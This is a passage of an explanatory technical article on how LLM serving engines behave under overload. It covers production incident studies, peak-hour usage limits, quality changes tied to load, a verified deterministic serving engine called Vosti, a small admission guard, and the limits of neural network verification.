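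The tests used an 8-billion-parameter model on machines with one A10 GPU each, a much smaller setup than a commercial service. Qian and colleagues took the ten-minute restart time from earlier work. Overload may weaken the protection, because the duplicate caches occupy spare GPU memory and KevlarFlow discards them when memory runs short. If a machine then fails during a surge, the others could have to recompute its unfinished requests.

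### What incident records show

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's records from April to June 2025. The inference engine caused about 60% of them. Most of those were timeouts or exhausted resources, which together made up roughly 42% of all incidents.

Some long requests timed out at the front end even though the engine later completed them, so a timeout doesn't always mean that capacity has run out. Streaming output and other measures to keep connections alive cut one customer's timeout errors from 2.72% of requests to 0.47%. When bursts exceeded capacity, engineers limited the number of tokens waiting in the queue and slowed down individual clients.

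People were much slower than an automatic controller. In April, a quarter of the incidents took more than about 32 hours to resolve, and in May a quarter took more than 49. Engineers added capacity in about 10% of cases and rerouted traffic in 4%. They only monitored the problem or took no action in 48%.

Ranganathan and colleagues also mention speech models that occasionally produced malformed output under load, which caused errors in the programs that received it. So load can affect an answer's content as well as its timing. They don't explain the cause or say how often it happened.

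*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, from June 2020 to February 2024. About half of the serious incidents it analysed were performance problems, and 10.7% were low-quality responses. Across the wider set of generative AI incidents, people rather than monitors reported 38.3%, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Chen and colleagues note that users were often the ones to discover invalid answers. A slightly worse answer is harder to detect automatically than a long queue.

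Neither study shows how often planned fallbacks operate, because one that works usually doesn't become a serious incident.

### Limits at busy times

AI companies have been fairly open about limiting use when capacity is short. In March 2026, Anthropic first encouraged people to use Claude at quieter times by doubling the five-hour allowance outside weekday peak hours (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). Near the end of the promotion, it made the allowance run out faster during peak hours (TechRadar, *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours*, 2026). Weekly limits stayed the same, so this change mainly moved work to other times.

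Anthropic estimated that about 7% of users would reach limits they wouldn't have reached before. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the change affected Pro subscribers most and only about 2% of those on the larger Max 20x plan. In May, after a deal for more computing capacity, Anthropic removed the reduction for Claude Code, its programming tool, on the Pro and Max plans.

OpenAI brought back five-hour usage limits for ChatGPT Plus subscribers in August 2026, partly to manage its computing resources, Android Authority reported. OpenAI estimated that Plus subscribers could send 5 to 45 GPT-6 Astra messages per five-hour window in its Work and Codex tools. The more expensive Pro plans had no five-hour limit.

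In November 2026, DeepSeek notified some users that they could no longer resume long conversations after seven days of inactivity because it lacked computing capacity, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026). Users also reported daily quotas and a cap of about 40,000 Chinese characters per prompt. Old conversations have probably lost their caches, so resuming them takes a lot of computation.

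Many limits depend on each person's use rather than the current load. Under OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.5, Plus subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours before they got a smaller model. A heavy user could therefore get the smaller model even when load was low, and thousands of light users could overload the larger one without reaching their limits. For free users, the limits could also vary with "system conditions". Plus and Pro subscribers who used up their voice allowance also used to get a smaller model, but OpenAI removed this fallback in September 2026, leaving them with no voice answers.

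An unplanned shortage can disrupt more expensive plans before cheaper ones. On 10 February 2026, demand exceeded the capacity of the servers that ran GPT-5.2 for paying ChatGPT users, which had not fully recovered from an earlier reallocation. OpenAI refused some requests and moved servers from elsewhere, but had to remove some of them because they were incompatible. The incident lasted about 105 minutes, and the moves briefly disrupted ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan.

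### Stated policy and measured quality

Companies say less about whether answers get worse at busy times. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) states that the company never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It also describes three bugs that did lower quality. One initially sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer prompts. After a routine load-balancing change, that share reached 16% in the worst hour.

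This doesn't contradict the policy, which concerns deliberate reductions, but load-balancing software still caused users to get worse answers. Another bug gave wrong results only at certain batch sizes. Batch size usually varies with traffic, so quality may have unintentionally depended on load.

It is harder to say whether lowering reasoning effort counts as degrading a model. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives long delays as the reason, not a shortage of capacity, and calls the change a mistake, which the company reversed in April. It repeats that Anthropic never intentionally degrades its models. The model was the same, but it reasoned less by default, and users complained that it seemed less intelligent. A promise not to degrade the model therefore doesn't cover every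 setting that affects its answers.

Outsiders would struggle to check such a promise. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly at quiet times and 77% at busy ones. A tester who used separate random questions for each period would need about 2,900 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company's own tests can also miss changes of this size. Anthropic spent several weeks testing an instruction to write shorter answers and found no problem. After the release, it ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop.

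### Whether users are told

Users usually learn about limits, though not always from an official announcement. DeepSeek showed a notice that gave a reason. PiunikaWeb noted that Anthropic's change to peak hours came in an employee's post on X.

Claude Code displayed a message about the lower effort setting, and later versions showed the setting more prominently, but most users kept the default. Fortune (2026) reported that Pro users of Anthropic's Cowork tool and users of Claude's desktop version couldn't change the setting at the time. Anthropic's Boris Cherny rejected complaints that the company had not been open about the change. Telling users about a weaker setting helps them most when they can also change it.

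The rules for model switching are public, but a user also needs to know which model wrote a particular answer. In 2025, OpenAI showed a pop-up when someone reached the limit for its o3 model, and named the model at the top of each response. In the OpenAI forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), users claimed that a smaller model had written answers labelled as the larger one's. OpenAI staff replied that account activity can temporarily restrict access to some models, but gave no further details. These are individual reports, and the staff didn't connect them to load. If the reports are right, even a user who checks the label can't tell which model answered.

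Risvik and colleagues do not mention notifying Bing's users, who would see only that the Copilot tab had moved or disappeared. Bing's services already record the current state with every response, so a similar system could also report it to users. This would especially help programs that call a model automatically, because they could wait and retry when an answer matters.

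## What can be proved about an engine with a learned model inside

Planned fallbacks limit the harm an overload does, but some operators will also want proof that a particular kind of harm can't happen. How strong that proof can be depends on the guarantee they want. Computer scientists classify guarantees by the evidence that would disprove them.

### Which promises a log can disprove

A safety property requires that some bad event never happens, so a finite log can show a violation. "Every admitted request gets its answer within 60 seconds" is a safety property, because one request still unanswered after 61 seconds disproves it. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as "every admitted request eventually gets an answer". No finite log can disprove this, because the answer might still come after the log ends. Adding a time limit, such as the 60 seconds in the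 first example, turns a liveness property into a safety property.

A promise about percentiles is statistical, so late answers can be evidence against it without disproving it. Suppose an operator promises that 95% of answers arrive within 60 seconds, and 10 of the next 100 are late. If the promise is true and each answer has an independent 5% chance of being late, 10 or more late answers in 100 would still occur about 3% of the time.

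"Robust under load" can refer to several kinds of property. "Never more than 500 requests waiting" is a safety property, which an engine can enforce by refusing the next request when the queue is full. Queueing stability is a probabilistic property, so a long queue in a log doesn't refute it. Without a time limit, recovery after a surge is a liveness property, so an engine stuck in a metastable state for four hours hasn't yet violated it. Showing that an answer depends on load requires two logs that record different answers to the same request.

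Tsai concludes from this classification that software can enforce many safety properties while the engine runs, by refusing or reordering requests, but that it can't enforce a 95th-percentile limit in the same way, because no single request breaches it.

Enforcement also depends on whether an estimate is too high or too low. Suppose an engine is meant to drop requests that can't meet their deadlines. If every request is known to take at least 236 milliseconds, the engine can safely drop one with 200 milliseconds left. If every request is also known to take at most 660 milliseconds, it can safely start one with 700 left. A request with 400 left may or may not finish in time, so an engine that drops only requests certain to miss their deadlines will still run some that miss them. Tsai's guard, a small program that controls admissions, follows this rule, but its 236-millisecond figure is the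 median of 12 measurements, not a proved minimum.

### How load changes the model's scores

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities the engine uses to pick the next token. Each logit comes from long sums, and the rounding depends on how the GPU divides up those sums.

A machine that keeps four significant digits can get two different totals when it adds 1,000, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them in order, each addition gives 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, so the total is 1,000. If one processor adds the first two numbers while another adds the last two, the partial sums are 1,000 and 0.8, and their total of 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001.

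GPU programs choose between such methods according to the batch size. When the batch is large, each processor can take a whole sum, but a small batch has too few sums to keep all the processors busy, so the program may split each one into pieces. *LLM-42* (2026) describes this splitting for matrix multiplication, the most common and time-consuming operation. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from attention code, where the batch size determines how many pieces the program divides the KV cache into. The tiny differences then spread through the layers and can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

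Load also affects some models in a way that doesn't involve rounding. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. If the experts have limited capacity, other users' tokens can affect which expert processes a given token, as *DiFR* (2025) points out.

GPU programs that divide a sum the same way for every batch size are slower, because no single way is fastest for every batch. In an example from *CoRun*, a batch of four already keeps the processors busy, but the fixed method still splits each sum and needs an extra step to add the pieces together.

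### A proof that covers the whole engine

Even with fixed GPU programs, an engine processes the same request differently when it is busy than when it is quiet. When busy, it may split the prompt into smaller chunks, reuse another request's cache, or evict a half-finished answer. When it resumes an evicted request, it processes the answer's earlier tokens in prefill, although it first produced them in decode.

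In September 2026, a group at Duke University released *Vosti*, an LLM serving engine with a proof that none of this changes the logits. The proof is the most complete so far for a working engine of this kind.

The definition of determinism used here compares two runs with the same model, software and hardware. If a request in one run has the same prompt and initial random sampler state as a request in the other, their logits must match bit for bit and their tokens must be the same at every position both answers reach. For example, if one request has produced 100 tokens and the other 60, the first 60 must agree.

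An engine that never produces a token satisfies this definition of determinism, because there is no output to compare. The Duke group states that determinism is not a liveness property, so it doesn't guarantee that an admitted request will be scheduled, make progress or finish. The definition doesn't require correct answers either, so an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy it.

The proof has two layers:

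1. The engine layer treats each GPU program as an unknown function whose result for a request depends only on that request's own input. On this assumption, the proof shows that every entry in the KV cache always equals what the model would compute by reading the same text from scratch. The logits then depend only on the prompt and the tokens produced so far. Two identical requests therefore get the same first token, which gives them the same text for the next step, and so on. Verus, a tool for checking proofs about programs in the language Rust, checks this argument.
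2. The GPU layer justifies the assumption. A second tool compares a GPU program's run on a whole batch with its run on one request alone. It pairs up the operations that affect this request and uses an automatic solver to check that they occur in the same order with the same inputs.

Attention complicates the second layer. When an engine processes a whole prompt at once, the GPU program may visit blocks of later text that the current token must ignore, whereas in decode those blocks don't exist yet. The tool has to prove that visiting such a block leaves every bit of the running result unchanged.

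The group designed the engine to make the proof possible. Vosti chooses its GPU programs at startup and never switches between them based on load. If it has no verified program for a task, it rejects the task. Like other engines, it finds reusable caches by hash, a short code computed from the text, but it then compares the actual tokens, because two texts can have the same hash.

The guarantee still depends on unverified software and hardware, including the compiler that turns the GPU programs into machine code, the GPU itself, and the 17,182-line tool that checks the GPU layer. The link between the two layers is also unverified, because Verus accepts the results about GPU programs as assumptions. The proof also assumes that all numbers in the attention calculation are finite, which the engine doesn't check as it runs. The calculation ignores a token by multiplying its values by zero, but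 zero times infinity is not zero in computer arithmetic, so an infinite value in an ignored token could still affect the result.

The proof covers one GPU and a fixed setup, so answers may differ after a change of hardware or compiler. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which would need a way to choose experts independently of the rest of the batch.

### Mismatches in existing deterministic modes

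vLLM and SGLang both offer a mode meant to remove the effect of batching. The Duke group tested these modes on an H200 GPU by processing the same text in different ways and comparing the complete sets of logits. On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons with either of two attention programs, FlashAttention 3 (FA3) and Triton. SGLang's mode also matched every time with FA3. With Triton, it matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between prefill and decode.

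On Gemma3-4B, every production mode produced mismatches in every category. The table gives the number of exact matches:

| Engine and mode | Different batches (of 296) | Different prompt chunks (of 90) | Prefill against decode (of 384) | Cached against recomputed (of 14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM, default | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
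| SGLang, default | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

The group traced some of the mismatches to their causes. Some of Gemma's layers look only at a window of recent tokens. With FA3, both engines use the longest text in the batch to decide whether to enforce that window, and this decision also changes how they divide the sums. One user's long document can therefore alter the rounding in another user's short request. In SGLang's Triton version, prefill and decode use different numerical methods, so their results differ even when the batch is the same.

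A mismatch in the logits doesn't always change the chosen token, and the group doesn't claim the mismatches are bugs. Keeping results independent of the batch is a narrower aim than keeping them independent of everything an engine may vary. But an operator who tested vLLM's mode only on Llama would have seen 784 matches out of 784 and might have expected the same from Gemma.

Vosti matched in all 784 comparisons on each of seven Llama and Gemma models, 5,488 in total. These tests exercise the compiler and the GPU, which the proof assumes work correctly, but only the proof covers untested batches and cache states.

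### What determinism costs in speed

In decode, Vosti produced tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but in prefill it was slower than both vLLM and SGLang. In a simulated agent workload, where decode took over 90% of the time, it completed sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. It was still slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both engines' default modes.

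These speed tests ran only four requests or sessions at a time, so they don't show how Vosti behaves under overload. Its slow prefill could be a weakness there, because an engine that loses its stored conversations has to process them again, and the slower its prefill, the smaller the load at which it can get stuck. The proof would still hold in that state, but users would receive the correct logits far too late.

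### A small guard around an unverified scheduler

Tsai's approach leaves most of the engine unproved. Many services use a learned component to decide which requests to admit, and nobody can prove that its predictions are good. In Tsai's approach, the component only makes suggestions, and the guard decides. Its predictions may be wrong for any request, but the component can't use up the admissions reserved for priority requests, move ordinary requests ahead of them, change who counts as a priority customer or raise the limit on answer length.

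In the main experiment, the guard kept the share of late priority requests at zero, compared with 86–94% without it. The guarantee behind this result is a formula. If the guard admits at most B priority requests per window, the engine runs C requests at a time and no request takes longer than s, then a priority request finishes within

s × (1 + ⌈B/C⌉).

It may have to wait for a running request to finish, and then the priority requests run in groups of C.

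The main experiment reserved six admissions and ran four requests at a time. With s = 660 milliseconds, the theorem's limit is 1,980 milliseconds, which is longer than the 1,820-millisecond deadline, so the theorem doesn't explain why the requests were all on time. They were on time because they never all arrived together, and no more than three priority requests were ever waiting.

The formula also requires that priority requests don't pile up from one window to the next, which Tsai assumes without proof. The value of s is also measured rather than proved. The longest priority request in the 40 runs took 601 milliseconds, but requests in a batch slow each other down, so a typical priority request took 386 milliseconds under light load and 460 during a flood of ordinary requests. Tsai considers proving a limit on this slowdown the most important open problem for the approach.

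The experiments show what happens when other assumptions fail:

| Assumption | Result when it failed |
| --- | --- |
| The reservation fits within capacity | At 119% of capacity, 69% of priority requests were late |
| Capacity doesn't fall | After throughput dropped by 62%, 117 of 120 priority requests were late |
| Priority requests are similar in size | With some long answers mixed in, 62% of admitted priority requests were late |
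| The priority label is correct | After a label swap, all five priority requests were late |

(The last row comes from a different admission system, a Kubernetes component called Flow Control, running on simulated model servers. Tsai swapped the labels deliberately. The guard avoids this fault by taking the label from the customer's verified identity, so it depends on that identity being right.)

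A reservation slightly above capacity can pass a short test. Waiting times grew by 190 milliseconds a second at 119% of capacity, so they should grow by about 40 milliseconds a second at 104%. At that rate, one second of slack should last about 25 seconds. Tsai saw no late requests at 104%, but a longer run should produce them.

In the test with bursty traffic, the guard refused a third of priority requests, but without it about 90% were late. The guard can also let the excess requests compete with ordinary ones instead of refusing them. When the deadline was loose, this reduced the share of priority requests refused or late from 35% to 5%. When the deadline was tight, the extra requests reduced the share of reserved requests served on time from 77% to 69%.

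Whether a refusal breaks the contract can depend on when the windows for counting requests start. Suppose the contract guarantees three admissions per second, and six requests arrive evenly spread between 0.5 and 1.0 seconds. A guard whose windows start on the whole second admits three and refuses three. But if the contract's windows start at 0.75 seconds, three requests fall in one window and three in the next, so the customer was entitled to all six. In the bursty tests, the guard admitted every request guaranteed under its own window timing, but as few as 67% of those guaranteed under the least favourable timing.

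When requests were similar in size, a fixed limit for each class of customer protected priority requests as well as the guard did. vLLM's own priority scheduler also kept priority requests on time when the deadline was loose. At tighter deadlines, 15–46% of them were late because vLLM didn't interrupt requests that were already running.

### What ten successful runs establish

The 31% upper limit on the guard's failure rate comes from the ten runs at each setting of the learned component. If the true chance of a bad run were 31%, all ten runs would be good about 2.5% of the time, which is the cut-off for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

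Requests in the same run share a queue, so if one is late, the next probably will be too. The 720 priority requests in the ten runs at each setting therefore provide much less evidence than 720 separate experiments. Tsai could have calculated a much lower upper limit, about 0.5% per request, but only by treating the requests as independent. Combining all 40 runs would give an upper limit of about 9%, but Tsai doesn't do this because the four settings may have different failure rates.

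Lowering the limit to 1% by the same method would take about 370 runs without a failure at each setting. The result would still apply only to traffic like the test traffic.

Simulation can cover more settings, but it has a similar weakness. Tsai built a quick check that predicts, before deployment, whether priority requests will meet their deadlines. Across 1,320 overloaded combinations of settings and deadlines, 97% of those it approved met the deadline on real GPUs. Among the hard cases close to capacity, only 17% of its approvals were right.

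The check used the median service time. With the 99th percentile instead, it made no wrong approvals but rejected 19% of the combinations that would have worked. The absence of wrong approvals was partly because the percentile was set and checked on the same data. In a related test below full capacity, Tsai set the percentile from one run and checked it against nine others, and about 10% of the approvals were wrong.

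### Verifying the network itself

Neither Vosti nor the guard requires knowing what the model has learned. A separate field, neural network verification, tries to prove facts about the trained network. A verifier takes a network, a set of possible inputs and a claim about the outputs. It either proves the claim for every input in the set or finds a counterexample. For an image classifier, the claim might be that no change of up to 1/255 in each colour value alters the label.

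Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best verification tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. A tool written with Claude Code over two months came second, with 3,108.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Llama3.1-8B, one of the smaller models in Vosti's tests, has nearly 60 times as many. The networks in the Transformer benchmark had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters each. The benchmark's designers used fewer layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. Work on larger language models has begun, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 project called ZonoGPT.

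Networks can be hard to verify for reasons other than size. The verifier α,β-CROWN left unsolved 2,994 of 60,000 problems on six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, even with 1,000 seconds for each problem. Verifiers also make mistakes. One tool that ranked highly in a verification competition gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organizers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every positive answer.

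Even a perfect verifier for large models wouldn't show whether an answer will arrive on time. The competition's problems concern what a network outputs for a given input, not how long it takes. To prove a limit on a language model's running time without a cap on output length, a verifier would have to show that the end token appears within, say, 1,000 steps for every possible prompt, and each step's input includes all the tokens before it. That proof still wouldn't cover how long a request waits behind other requests.

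The network in the proof can also differ from the network in the engine, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but the engine rounds. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one system and invalid on another, and they fixed the software version to make their judgments repeatable. In a busy engine, the rounding can change from one batch to the next, so a property proved in exact arithmetic with no safety margin might fail for a borderline input at some loads.

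Verification may be more useful for the small networks that help run an engine. One group of verification competition problems uses networks with 33,000 to 37 million parameters for tasks inside computer systems, such as choosing the quality of a video stream. The claims to be proved include limits on prediction error and that a larger input gives a larger output. A verifier might prove that a learned scheduler never predicts a shorter wait when the queue gets longer. That would rule out some absurd decisions, though the predicted wait could still be wrong.

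### Cheaper proofs and the problem of specifications

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was a strong reason not to verify a whole engine. Vosti has 64,952 lines of proof for 14,043 lines of engine code. AI has now made far longer proofs practical. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. That is more than 600 times the length of Vosti's proof, though lines in different proof languages aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes another such project, which had been expected to take years.

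Deciding what to prove and which assumptions about load to accept is still difficult, but the length of the proof is probably no longer the main obstacle.

A recent result in physics shows how the human work shifts from understanding a proof to checking what has been proved. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved one half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists checked that the formal version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. They could check the formal version without that understanding because the problem already had an official statement.

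LLM serving engines have no such agreed statement. The Duke group had to write its own definition of determinism because earlier work had defined only parts of it. The engine's specification is 876 lines, little more than 1% of the length of the proof, but a mistake there would matter more than one in the proof. This is because Verus would reject a faulty proof but can't detect that a correctly proved statement leaves out something users need, such as a guarantee that they will get an answer.

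Tsai's work contains similar errors in what is promised, which a longer proof wouldn't fix. An engine can keep a promise to admit a minimum number of priority requests by admitting every request, but under overload such an engine served only 8–13% of the guaranteed requests on time. Counting requests instead of tokens let a few long answers delay the others.

A timing guarantee doesn't have to involve the network's weights. Suppose an engine accepts prompts of up to 2,000 tokens, caps answers at 1,000 and has room for 150,000 tokens in memory. It holds at most 50 requests at a time and refuses the rest, so it never needs to evict one. Each step processes up to 2,050 tokens, serving requests in decode first and then prompts in order of arrival, so every step has room for at least one whole prompt. An admitted request therefore gets its first token within 50 steps and its last within 1,049.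 If no step takes longer than 100 milliseconds, every admitted request finishes within 105 seconds, including any wait for the step already running when it arrives.

This guarantee holds for any model that fits the step time and for any pattern of arrivals. Retries can't break it, because the engine refuses them too when it is full. A proof about the actual code would be long, but AI could probably write much of it. But the 100-millisecond limit depends on the hardware, and a GPU that lowers its clock speed could exceed it.

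The guarantee also doesn't cover people whose requests the engine refuses. Guaranteeing that nobody is refused requires an assumption about when requests arrive. If requests are always at least 2.1 seconds apart, there are never more than 50 in progress, and the engine can accept every one. But if 60 people send a request at the same moment, it has to refuse ten. A proof about the software can't establish how far apart future requests will be, although the operator can measure the spacing of past ones.

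Tsai suggests that a guard should monitor whether its assumptions hold and adjust its guarantees when they don't. In a preliminary test, after throughput had dropped by 62%, lowering the reservation kept every admitted priority request on time, but the guard had to refuse 83% of priority requests.
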